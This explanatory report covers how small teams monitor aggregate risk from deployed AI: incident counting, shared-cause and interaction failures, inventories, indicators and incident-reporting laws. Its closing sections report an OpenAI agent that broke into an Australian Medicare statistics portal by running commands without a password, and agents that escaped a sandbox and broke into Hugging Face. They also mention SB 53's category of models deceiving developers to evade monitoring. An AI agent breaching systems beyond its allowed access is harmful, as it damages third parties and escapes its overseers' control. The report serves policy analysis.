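# Monitoring aggregate risk across many deployed AI systems: what a small team can observe and what it cannot

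## How risk adds up across many AI systems, and who watches it

Aggregate risk is the combined chance and size of harm from all the AI systems in use in an industry. Regulators, AI companies and a few non-profit groups try to judge it by monitoring systems after release. They gather reports of incidents, search company data for failures, and check whether harm is growing faster than use. Their teams are small, often tens of people covering an entire industry, and thousands of the products they monitor can use the same AI model.

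### The basic terms

Suppose a pharmacy chain puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about medicines. The company that developed the model behind the chatbot is the provider. The pharmacy chain, which put the model to use, is the deployer. The chatbot on that website, doing that one job, is a deployment. If the chain also uses the model to sort job applications, it has two deployments. A rival chain's chatbot may well run on the same model.

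Suppose the chatbot tells a customer that two drugs are safe to take together, and the customer takes both and ends up in hospital. This is an incident, meaning an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. Exposure is the number of opportunities for harm, here the number of conversations about medicines. Ten incidents in ten thousand conversations would be alarming, and ten in ten million much less so, but the incident count is the same in both cases.

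People disagree about what counts as an AI incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition as of July 2025, and the definitions compared in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) still differ. If a pharmacist catches a chatbot's mistake in time, the event fits the AI Incident Database's definition, which includes near harms, but not the EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident", which mostly requires harm that has already happened. People also disagree about how to count incidents. If one model gives the same wrong answer to 400 customers of a dozen pharmacy chains, that could be one incident, twelve, or 400. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem, and anyone who wants a total for an industry has to choose a way of counting.

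### Why watching starts after release

Providers test their systems before release, but they can only test for failures that somebody thought of. After release, people attack the systems and use them for purposes nobody planned for, and the systems behave in ways that did not show up in controlled conditions.

In April 2026, an empty robotaxi operated by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. It detected the water and slowed down, but kept going. That same day, Waymo restricted where its cars could drive, and four days later it decided on a recall, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), published by the US vehicle regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

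Waymo could act on one incident on a wet road because it owns every car and knows which software each one runs. A provider whose model is built into other companies' products may have no list of those products or the model versions they run. The developer of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, does not see how people use it at all.

Risk adds up across AI systems through volume, shared causes and interactions between systems, and a monitor who checks them one at a time can miss risk from any of these sources.

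### Volume

If each query has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, a billion queries a day will produce about 1,000 harmful answers a day. A test of 1,000 queries has about a 0.1% chance of producing even one, and a tester would need roughly three million queries for a 95% chance of seeing one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

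Real queries are not all equally dangerous, so the general formula gives each its own probability. If query *i* produces the bad behaviour with probability *pᵢ*, the chance of at least one bad output in *n* queries is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Jones and colleagues call this quantity "aggregate risk". Their use of the term is narrower because it covers only one model and leaves out how severe the harm is. If every *pᵢ* is one in a million, the formula gives 63% for a million queries and more than 99.99% for ten million.

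The same researchers found a way to forecast risk at large volumes from a small test. They estimate how likely each query is to draw out the bad behaviour, for instance by asking it many times, so that even a query the model usually refuses gets a score. Then they fit a line through the ten highest scores and extend it to the volumes expected in use. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. These forecasts are useful to a provider deciding whether to release a model, but they assume that the test queries resemble real ones, and a fit to ten points depends a lot on which queries were in the test.

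A small percentage of users can also be a large number of people. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that around 0.15% of the users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at about 850 million in December 2025, which makes roughly 1.3 million people a week. These conversations count as exposure rather than incidents, because the chatbot may answer each one well or badly. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the number of bad answers to such conversations in the United States rose between 2024 and 2025 even though the share of bad answers fell, because use grew faster than the chatbots improved. A reviewer who looked only at the quality of each product would have seen the improvement and missed the rise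 in the number of bad answers.

A large number of harms can also build up across deployers, even if none of them runs a large system. If 500 companies each had a chatbot that caused two minor harms a month (illustrative figures), each company would see too few to seem serious, but the industry would cause 12,000 a year.

### Shared cause

Waymo's cars run common driving software, so a fault found in one car is usually present in many others. On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car drove past ramp-closure signs into a freeway construction zone in Phoenix. Five more such events followed on 19 April, and on 18 May seven cars entered lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo estimated that 100% of the 3,871 vehicles recalled as a result had the defect. Most of them had presumably never encountered a stretch of road that would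 trigger it.

A shared cause of failure can make the worst day much worse without changing the average. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each run an AI system with a 1% chance of failing on any given day (again, the figures are illustrative). If the systems fail independently, about ten fail per day. Nearly every day has between 3 and 20 failures, and a day with 100 will almost certainly never happen. If all 1,000 hospitals instead rely on one model that has a 1% chance of failing on any given day, the average is still ten. But on about 99 days out of 100 no system fails, and on the remaining day every hospital loses its system at once, so none can help its neighbours. An inspector who visits only one hospital would find a 1% daily failure rate in both cases.

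AI systems can fail together because of something they share other than a model. When the power went out in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars needed help at the same moment. A robotaxi that is unsure what to do generally stops and asks for remote assistance, which is a sensible design for one car. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. Koopman thought the company could not cope with so many requests at once and should have suspended service earlier. Koopman also asked what would have happened in an earthquake, with thousands of stopped robotaxis blocking the roads. Testing one car would not have revealed this weakness, because it lay in the help desk that all the cars shared.

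### Interaction

In August 2024, people living beside a San Francisco parking lot complained that empty Waymo cars were waking them at night by honking at one another. One neighbour, Randol White, told the Los Angeles Times that the honking had gone on at all hours for two weeks (*Driverless Waymo taxis disturb peace, sleep in Bay Area by honking*, 2024). Waymo had recently added a feature that sounds the horn when another vehicle reverses too close. A company spokesperson said that the feature worked well in the city but that Waymo had not expected it to go off so often in its own lots (GM Authority, 2024). As the robotaxis parked there, they kept setting off one another's horns, which heise online's *Honking in parking lots at night* describes as chain reactions. Waymo then changed the software.

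Each car was working as designed. The noise was an interaction effect, an outcome that systems produce together but none would produce alone. A tester could examine every car in the lot separately and pass them all. Testing them in pairs would be better, but the number of pairs grows quickly, from 1,225 for 50 cars to 499,500 for 1,000 systems. Testing chains of three or more would add to that.

Feedback between automated systems can cause honking that keeps a street awake, but between automated traders it can do much more harm. One of the AI Incident Database's standard examples is a trading algorithm that set off a market "flash crash" in which billions of dollars changed hands. AI agents that send messages and make purchases widen the range of systems that can affect one another this way.

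Interaction is the hardest of the three to plan for, because nobody has a list of all the ways systems might interact. For the other two, a team that knows the failure rate and the exposure can multiply them, and a team that knows which deployments rely on which model can at least list what would fail together.

### Who watches

Four kinds of organisation monitor AI systems in use, and each tends to learn of trouble from a different direction.

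Sector supervisors oversee industries that existed before AI, such as banking, road vehicles and medical devices. They first see harm in familiar forms, such as a crash, a disputed loan or an injured patient, and a complaint may not identify the model involved. But people already know where to complain. In 2025 the Austin school district sent NHTSA a letter documenting 19 occasions on which Waymo cars had passed its school buses illegally, one of them moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, as Michigan Public (2025) reported. Waymo's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, mentions 12 related citations and a software update that reached all affected vehicles by 17 November. The district then told NHTSA of five more incidents that month, after Waymo had said it had made updates to fix the problem, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix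 illegal school bus passing* (2025). The district had no access to the software, but its reports provided the evidence that the repair might be incomplete, and NHTSA asked Waymo for more details.

AI-specific offices are newer. The EU AI Office receives reports of serious incidents from providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of "critical safety incidents" from developers of frontier models. Both offices first learn of the worst events, through the companies' own accounts. The pharmacy chatbot's everyday mistakes would not reach either office. The EU AI Office also doesn't receive all of Europe's reports, because those on "high-risk" systems go to national authorities. Mengesha and colleagues note that no one has a mandate to combine the two sets of reports.

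AI companies have the most direct view of how their models are used. They run automated filters on what goes into and comes out of their models, send flagged conversations to slower and more thorough checks, and periodically review stored logs. They can notice a strange pattern before anyone complains, but they cannot see harm that never comes up in the conversation, such as a customer ending up in the hospital. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the cases.

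Companies also have a reason not to write down what they find. McGregor (2026) points out in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that a plaintiff's lawyer would ask for a careful written record of harms. McGregor founded the AI Incident Database hoping that companies and governments would share their incidents with it, and after eight years of work describes that hope as largely unmet.

Public incident databases draw mostly on press coverage. The AI Incident Database opened to the public in November 2020. Anyone can submit a report, and editors decide which reports become numbered incidents. The numbering had reached 1828 by mid-November 2026. The site names two incident editors, and one of them, Daniel Atherton, has contributed 902 new incidents. With so few editors, what gets recorded depends on where they look. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes how reports of faked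 videos around Kosovo's election led to a deliberate search of earlier local press coverage. That search produced a cluster of Kosovo entries among the 148 incidents added between May and July. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, automates the same job. Its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* draws on a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day, and language models sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and everything else. The *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* gives the daily yield as about 10 in one place and 30 in another. By November 2026 the monitor's total was about 18,935, ten times the other database's figure. Much of the gap comes from the monitor's method,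 which that month classed Norway's limits on new data centres and a German official's forecast of job losses as hazards.

Mengesha and colleagues searched both databases for US conversations in 2025 in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or suicide, or failed to discourage it. They found 12 matching entries in the AI Incident Database and 77 in the OECD's, which fell to three individual cases after they removed duplicates and general articles. Using OpenAI's percentages and public figures on chatbot use, they estimated that there were about 4 million such conversations that year. That estimate applies one company's data to the whole market and could be well off. Even if it were a hundred times too high, the press would have picked up about one conversation in ten thousand.

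## Deciding what to count: inventories, indicators and monitoring questions

The press reports so few failures that a team monitoring an industry has to look for them itself, which requires knowing where the AI systems are. The team can then choose a few figures to collect regularly and turn its worries into questions it can answer by counting.

### Listing the deployments

Monitors mostly find deployments through registers, surveys and supervisory returns. A register is a standing list that organisations have to keep current. A survey is a set of questions sent to many firms, which can often decline to answer. A supervisory return is a form that a regulated firm has to file, usually on a fixed schedule. Adding a question about AI to an existing return takes little work, but only supervised firms will receive it. A banking supervisor, for example, may have no power to require a return from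 the company that supplies half its banks with chatbots.

Every such list depends on what counts as AI. Suppose a lender has 30 older statistical models and 8 machine-learning models that score loan applicants, plus 2 chatbots that answer customers' questions (illustrative figures). The lender would report 2 systems if a supervisor asked about generative AI and 10 if the supervisor asked about machine learning. California's legal definition of an automated decision system also includes statistical models, but it covers only systems that produce something like a score or a recommendation that feeds into a decision about people. Under that definition, the lender would report 38 systems and leave out the chatbots. If a supervisor changed definitions between two surveys, the reported number of AI systems could rise sharply even though the lender's systems had not changed.

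### California's state agencies: from none to six

In 2023 California passed a law requiring its Department of Technology to list every "high-risk" automated decision system that state agencies use or propose to use. A system is high-risk if it assists or replaces human decisions that have "a legal or similarly significant effect", including decisions about credit, health care and criminal justice. For its first inventory, *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), the department asked 204 agencies about their systems. Of the 198 that replied, none reported a high-risk system.

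That was hard to believe. The non-profit news site CalMatters (2025) pointed out that the corrections department scores most prisoners on how likely they are to reoffend. The employment department had paused unemployment benefits for 1.1 million people in 2020 after using software to score claimants for fraud, and some 600,000 of the claims turned out to be legitimate. Jonathan Porat, the technology department's chief technology officer, told CalMatters that the department knew only what agencies reported, and that it was up to the agencies to interpret the law. Victoria Copeland and Stevie Glaberson, who study government technology, asked for the data behind the inventory and received one spreadsheet with "no" entered for each agency, as they describe in CalMatters' *California's AI transparency law for state government use was destined to fail* (2026).

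The second inventory, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), lists six systems in use. The corrections department has three, which it uses to plan prisoners' rehabilitation, predict reoffending and respond to parole violations. California State University has two, one that monitors students for cheating during online exams and one that flags essays AI may have written. The sixth is the employment department's fraud detection software.

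The legal definition of "high-risk" had not changed in between, and at least some of the systems were old. The corrections department had used one of them, COMPAS, for at least a decade, according to CalMatters' *California admits using high-risk AI*. The number of agencies on the list had fallen from 204 to 182, mainly because the state university now appeared as one entry instead of 24.

The department attributed the higher count to more thorough checking, including meetings with agencies. But it describes holding these meetings with agencies that had already reported a high-risk system. They could lead to a system being taken off the list, and seven were removed, but they could not reveal a system that an agency never mentioned. Late additions also depended on agencies coming forward. So the corrections and employment departments probably changed their own reading of the law, perhaps partly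 because of the bad press.

The law is open to different readings. It lists six areas of life after the word "including", and unemployment benefits are not among them. An official who thought the list was complete could have left out the fraud software in good faith. In 2026 the employment department reported the software under a category of its own, "unemployment insurance".

Some of the seven removals also depended on the wording. The Department of Finance had listed an AI tool for analysing bills, then withdrew it because it affected no individual and produced no "simplified output". That seems right for this tool, but the same test could exclude a language model that writes a long assessment of someone's benefit claim, while including a much cruder tool that scores the claimant from one to five.

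The count of six is therefore a minimum. Copeland and Glaberson name two systems that are still missing, including one that has led to cuts in home care for disabled people, and the courts and the University of California do not have to report. The count is also a poor measure of how many people the systems affect, since a tool that scores most of the state's prisoners takes up one row, as would a tool that one office tried on a dozen people.

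A small team could learn more by checking some of the agencies that answered "no", of which there were 171 after corrections. Suppose the team picked 20 at random, went through their software contracts and asked what each product was for. If, for example, two of the 20 had a high-risk system, the team could expect about 17 such agencies among the 171. If none did, it still could not rule out as many as 20. The team would also need to confirm that each product was in use because, as Porat noted, an agency may not use what it has bought. Somebody on the team would have to understand the products, too. The Federation of American Scientists, a US policy group, calls California a cautionary example and argues that inventories only work when people with technical skills support them.

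### Choosing indicators

Even a complete list would not show whether risk is rising. For that, a team needs indicators, which are regularly collected figures that measure a risk directly or by proxy. Financial supervisors have done much of the work on indicators, and the Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) is a useful guide to what they collect. The Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, surveyed its members in early 2025 and got 28 responses, from one international organisation and authorities in 19 jurisdictions.

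A large majority of authorities collected data on how widely financial firms had adopted AI, most often through surveys. Participation was usually voluntary. Most authorities collected the data ad hoc. Fewer than half collected it every year, and none collected it more often.

Voluntary surveys can badly misstate how many firms use AI if users and non-users respond at different rates. Suppose 400 of 1,000 firms use AI, and half of them respond, but only a quarter of the non-users do, perhaps because they have nothing to report. The supervisor receives responses from 200 users and 150 non-users, and concludes that 57% of firms use AI when the true figure is 40%. A survey can also underestimate use if the firms with the most sensitive uses don't respond. One authority got a very high response rate to a voluntary survey, which it attributed to simple questions and a form that took little effort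 for firms with little to report.

The authorities found it harder to track vulnerabilities, meaning the ways AI could cause trouble for the financial system. A bank knows whether it uses AI to trade but not whether its competitors' models would sell the same bonds at the same moment, and only a few authorities collected any data on that. Many do collect reports of cyber incidents and problems with suppliers, but these cover all kinds of technology, and it can be difficult to pick out the cases that involve AI. Supervisors also struggle to judge how much a bank depends on a given AI service, because that takes detailed knowledge of how the bank works.

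The FSB proposes several dozen indicators for authorities to choose from. The six below show the range, and each leaves out information that a supervisor would need to get some other way.

| Indicator | Type | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Share of firms that use AI, by firm size, use and type of model | Direct | How heavily each firm relies on it. A bank that tries AI on ten loans counts the same as one that uses it for every loan. |
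| Share of firms' AI applications that come from outside suppliers | Direct | Models that firms bought and then modified. Some firms call these "third-party" and others "internally developed". |
| Number of critical AI services that rely on one supplier or on closely connected suppliers | Direct | Unconnected suppliers that build on the same model. |
| Firms' reports of serious incidents at their AI suppliers | Direct | Failures that nobody notices, such as a model that slowly gets worse at spotting fraud. |
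| AI patent applications by financial firms | Proxy | AI that firms buy rather than invent. |
| Number of firms using each popular ready-made model | Proxy | What they use it for. One firm may summarise emails with it while another trades. |

The patent figures show how far a proxy can differ from what it is meant to measure. The largest US banks filed more than 1,400 AI-related patent applications over ten years. AI's share of all their applications grew for most of that time, then levelled off for the last three years. Yet a US Census Bureau survey found that lenders' use of AI rose sharply in 2025. A supervisor with only the patent data might have thought that AI use in banking had stalled, when banks may have been buying AI rather than developing it.

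Some risks can be monitored only through proxies. The FSB says that no direct measure yet exists of whether AI leads traders to make similar trades. It points to a working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, who found that ChatGPT outages were associated with changes in trading volume, the variance of returns and the gap between buying and selling prices. If trading changes when a tool goes down, some traders were probably relying on it, but this does not show that the tool led them to make similar trades.

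Since that report, the FSB has concentrated on advice to firms. In June 2026 it published a draft of 12 practices for banks, insurers and others (Financial Stability Board, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, 2026). It released the final guidance in October (Lai, *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*, 2026). The practices cover matters such as board oversight, testing and supplier management. They could make individual firms safer, but they do not set out how to monitor a whole industry, so the 2025 indicators remain the better starting point for a supervisor.

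Supervisors' warnings have meanwhile become more urgent. In August 2026 the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, told finance ministers and central bank governors that cyber risk from the most advanced AI was the "most immediate concern". He asked firms to prepare for disruption that hits many of them at once, according to Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*. Canada's banking supervisor and FINRA, which oversees US brokers, have also described AI as a threat to financial stability. Randall (2026), in *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets*, lists stretched share prices among the reasons the three bodies gave. That risk comes from investing in AI, so even a complete inventory of the AI that banks use would not reveal it. A team should decide early whether to cover such risks.

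### Writing a monitoring question

"AI is making lending unfair" is a reasonable worry, but nobody can count it. It leaves open who is being treated unfairly, what an unfair decision looks like and over what period the team should look. Mengesha and colleagues propose a form called SORT for turning such a worry into a monitoring question. The letters stand for four things the team has to fix:

- **Subject:** who or what is at risk
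- **Opportunity:** what exposes them to the harm
- **Risk event:** the harm that the team will count
- **Timeframe:** the period it will cover

The finished question reads: among these subjects with this opportunity for harm, how many risk events are there in this period? The subjects need not be people. They can also be conversations, say, or deployments, so one worry can lead to several valid questions. Here are two for lending:

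- Among women who apply for a personal loan from a lender that scores applications with AI, how many does the lender refuse each year? (The team asks the same about men, to compare the two.)
- Among loan applications that a lender refuses after scoring them with AI, how many refusals rest on a factual mistake about the applicant each year?

In the first question, the subjects are applicants and the risk event is a refusal. In the second, the subjects are refused applications and the risk event is a mistake.

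Suppose that 100,000 women and 100,000 men apply each year (all figures in this example are illustrative). In the first year, lenders refuse 30% of the women and 25% of the men. In the second, they refuse 24% and 22%. The gap has shrunk from five percentage points to two, so lending has become fairer as measured by the first question.

To answer the second question, the team takes a random sample of 400 refusals each year and checks the facts in each file. It finds 20 mistakes in the first year and 60 in the second, so the error rate has risen from 5% to 15%. Sampling error of about two to four percentage points in each rate is too small to explain the rise. There were 55,000 refusals in the first year and 46,000 in the second, so the estimated number of mistaken refusals has risen from about 2,750 to 6,900, and by this measure lending has become much less fair.

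Both answers can be right. The lenders' models might have come to treat women and men more equally while confusing more applicants with other people of the same name. A team that had asked only the first question would have reported the improvement and missed the mistaken identities. The two problems also need different fixes, because cleaning up a lender's data can correct mistaken identities but may do nothing about a gap between women and men.

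Neither answer shows that AI is the cause. Women and men may differ in income or in the loans they ask for, and mistakes may also have risen at lenders that don't use AI. SORT is modelled on PICO, a form doctors use to frame questions about treatments, but it has no equivalent of PICO's C, which stands for comparison. SORT is built to follow a harm from one period to the next, and it does that well enough. But if the worry is that AI is making lending unfair, the team should put the same question to lenders that score applications without AI, though the two groups of lenders may have different customers.

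A question can also be too narrow. Mengesha and colleagues use a language model to search incident databases and sort the entries into full matches and partial matches, which fit only some of the question. If there are many partial matches for each full one, the question may be too specific. For example, a team might ask about women over 60 whom an AI system refused a car loan because of mistaken identity. If the team found one such case and 50 others that differed only in the applicant's age or the type of loan, it would do better to drop those details.

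Before collecting anything, the team should check whether the evidence could support an answer. Mengesha and colleagues prefer direct measurements from an authoritative source, which for the first lending question would be the lenders' own records. If there are none, an analyst can combine several partial sources or, if those are also missing, ask experts for a plausible range. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate if the experts cannot agree or the top of their range is more than 100 times the bottom. This is useful for a small team, which can then drop the question and spend its time on one it can answer.

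### How often to ask

A team that knows its monitoring questions can keep its surveys short. The Census Bureau survey that picked up the rise in lenders' use of AI asks businesses only two questions about AI, whether they currently use it to produce goods or services and whether they plan to within six months. The bureau publishes results every two weeks.

The usual alternative is a broad survey, run once a year or less often. It can cover suppliers, testing, human review and much else, but its results go out of date quickly. In June 2026 the FSB wrote that adoption appeared to have accelerated, but it cited a 2024 Bank of England survey on which firms were furthest ahead.

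Suppose a team oversees 300 lenders and spends two minutes on each answer it receives (illustrative figures). An annual survey of 80 questions brings in 24,000 answers and takes 800 hours. Asking three questions every quarter brings in 3,600 answers a year and takes 120 hours, which frees 680 hours for checking files and talking to lenders. If lenders rush to adopt a new scoring tool in February, an annual survey each January will reveal it eleven months later, while the quarterly survey could show it in April.

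A short survey cannot find something that nobody thought to ask about. A bank that used AI to summarise documents last year and uses it to approve loans this year would answer "yes" to the Census Bureau's first question both years. The Bureau's coverage of the largest financial firms is also uneven, and their failures would do the most damage.

A team with little time is still better off asking a few questions every quarter, as long as it uses some of the time it saves to interview lenders whose answers have changed. Several of the authorities that answered the FSB's survey similarly recommended cutting surveys down to a few high-value questions and following up with interviews. The team could add its questions to a return that lenders already file, which would also solve the problem of firms not replying. A broad survey every two or three years would then be enough to check whether the team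 is still asking the right questions.

The team will eventually have to change its definition of AI as the technology changes. When the definition changes, the team should ask both the old question and the new one for one round. If 40% of lenders say yes to the old wording and 55% to the new wording in the same month (again illustrative), 15 percentage points of any apparent rise come from the change in wording.

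## What the law makes companies report

A survey can show a monitoring team where AI is in use, but the team usually has to rely on the company involved to learn of a particular failure. Companies have reasons not to disclose failures, so several governments now require them to report their worst incidents. These laws are new and cover less than many people would expect. In June 2026 an AI agent broke into an Australian government website that holds health statistics, and probably none of the laws described here would have required its developer, OpenAI, to report it.

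### Who has to report what

The EU AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Article 73 applies to providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, so equivalent duties there come from the states.

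| Law | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (since August 2025) | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | A "serious incident": a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights | "Without undue delay" | The EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No duty to publish |
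| EU AI Act, Article 73 (in practice from December 2027) | Providers of high-risk systems | The same | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure | The authority in the country where the incident happened | No duty to publish |
| California, SB 53 (since January 2026) | Developers of frontier models | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury | The Office of Emergency Services, or for the 24-hour reports the police or another suitable authority | An anonymised yearly report from 2027 |
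| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | A yearly report by that office |

Article 55 prohibits "undue delay" in reporting, and a voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines. Companies that sign the code promise to file a first report within two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm.

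Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, groups it with the California and New York laws because all three combine published safety frameworks with incident reporting. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes Illinois as the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor might find an incident that the company missed or decided not to report.

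### What Europe's delay does to Article 73

The EU AI Act's first major amendment came into force in the summer of 2026, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reported. It postponed the rules for most high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Article 73 is in a different chapter and has formally applied since August 2026. But it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the postponed rules include those that decide which systems are high-risk. On the most natural reading, Article 73 will produce no reports before December 2027.

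Even then, the reports will cover only some of the systems in use. The Act generally exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the rules start to apply, unless the provider later significantly changes their design. A lender that bought a scoring tool in 2026 and never altered it could use it for years without Article 73 applying.

The delay also affects Article 72, which requires providers of high-risk systems to keep collecting and analysing data on how their systems perform after release. Where relevant, they must also analyse interactions with other AI systems, which few other laws mention. Providers do not have to submit the results regularly, though an authority can ask for the documents. This data could eventually be a better source for a monitoring team than the incident reports, because it covers systems that have not yet harmed anyone.

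### California's four kinds of incident

SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A company that found a way to train an equally capable model with less computing power could fall outside the law. The text, which the law firm Sidley hosts, recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- **Compromised weights:** someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
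- **Catastrophic harm:** a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law limits this to a few causes, such as help with making a weapon, a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control.
- **Loss of control:** the developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
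- **Deception:** a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Only deception can trigger a report before anyone has been harmed. This fits poorly with the legislature's reasons for the law. Lawmakers wrote that reports should inform the authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety" (*California SB 53 September 2025*, in the policy archive ETO AGORA, 2025), and an emerging risk has usually not injured anyone yet.

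Developers do not have to report deception that happens in an evaluation designed to bring it out. This exception applies only to deception. If a model escaped from a test of its hacking skills and someone died as a result, the developer would have to report a loss of control. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* makes the exception sound broader than it is by describing the law as expressly excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running in July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

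The report can be short. The section of the law reproduced by CounselStack, a legal research site, requires the state's form to ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. It does not list the model's version, the number of people affected or the deployers involved. A reviewer with six reports would need to ask for those details before judging whether the incidents had a common cause.

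### Confidential summaries and a yearly report

Large frontier developers, those with over $500 million in annual revenue, also have to send California a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Companies often use their strongest models internally before releasing them, and without these summaries nobody outside the company would know what risks it sees in that use.

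The summaries describe a company's view of the risk, so they need not list anything that went wrong. Cal OES must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, so a banking supervisor in California could not count on seeing them.

Incident reports are confidential too, because the law exempts them from public-records requests. Outsiders will instead get a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information", starting 1 January 2027. It will cover only incidents that Cal OES has reviewed, and must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Because so few companies develop frontier models, even a vague description might identify the one involved, so Cal OES could end up publishing little more than a total.

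California does not appear to have released the total number of reports received. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, whether the reporting portal had received any reports. Snow gave no number but said that Cal OES was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on their recent incidents and that OpenAI's had not met the threshold, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's page for its *Outcomes Review Hearing of SB 53 (Wiener) Statutes of 2025* lists a second hearing on 27 October, devoted to how the law was working. Lawmakers questioned AI executives and experts at that hearing, according to Leathley's *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*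 (2026).

If the first yearly report shows zero incidents, it will be hard to tell whether nothing serious happened or whether companies failed to notice incidents, decided that the ones they noticed did not qualify, or ignored the law. Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", the local news site Mission Local reported.

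### A test case: the Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. It tried to get non-public data from an Australian health agency and failed. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, where it found a way to run commands on the server without a password and retrieved both public and non-public files.

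*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages released to parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review that covered billions of agent runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, and said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or personal information. The government made the breach public later that month (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal it (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

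Under SB 53, OpenAI almost certainly did not have to report the breach. Nobody tampered with the model's weights or suffered an injury, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The agent got past another organisation's security, and the published timeline does not describe it deceiving OpenAI. Cal OES had already decided that the Hugging Face break-in, a much larger attack, fell below the threshold. A spokesperson told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

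The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force. The answer would probably have been the same if they had been, because both states started from California's law.

Article 73 would not have applied even without the delay, because the agent was not a high-risk system on the European market and the breach happened in Australia. Article 55 comes closer to applying because OpenAI provides models that fall under it. But a "serious incident" requires one of the listed harms, and none seems to have occurred. The breach arguably fits the code of practice's category for serious cybersecurity breaches, but it is less clear whether the code covers an internal agent that attacks a server outside Europe.

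If the breach had been reportable and OpenAI discovered it on 12 August, New York's 72-hour deadline would have expired on 15 August and California's 15-day deadline on 27 August. The email to Services Australia came two weeks after the later date. A legal deadline could have saved some time, but only after the discovery. Of the 83 days between the breach and the email, 54 had passed by the date OpenAI is known to have documented the breach. Because these deadlines start at discovery, a company that rarely checks its logs can take months to discover an incident without missing one.

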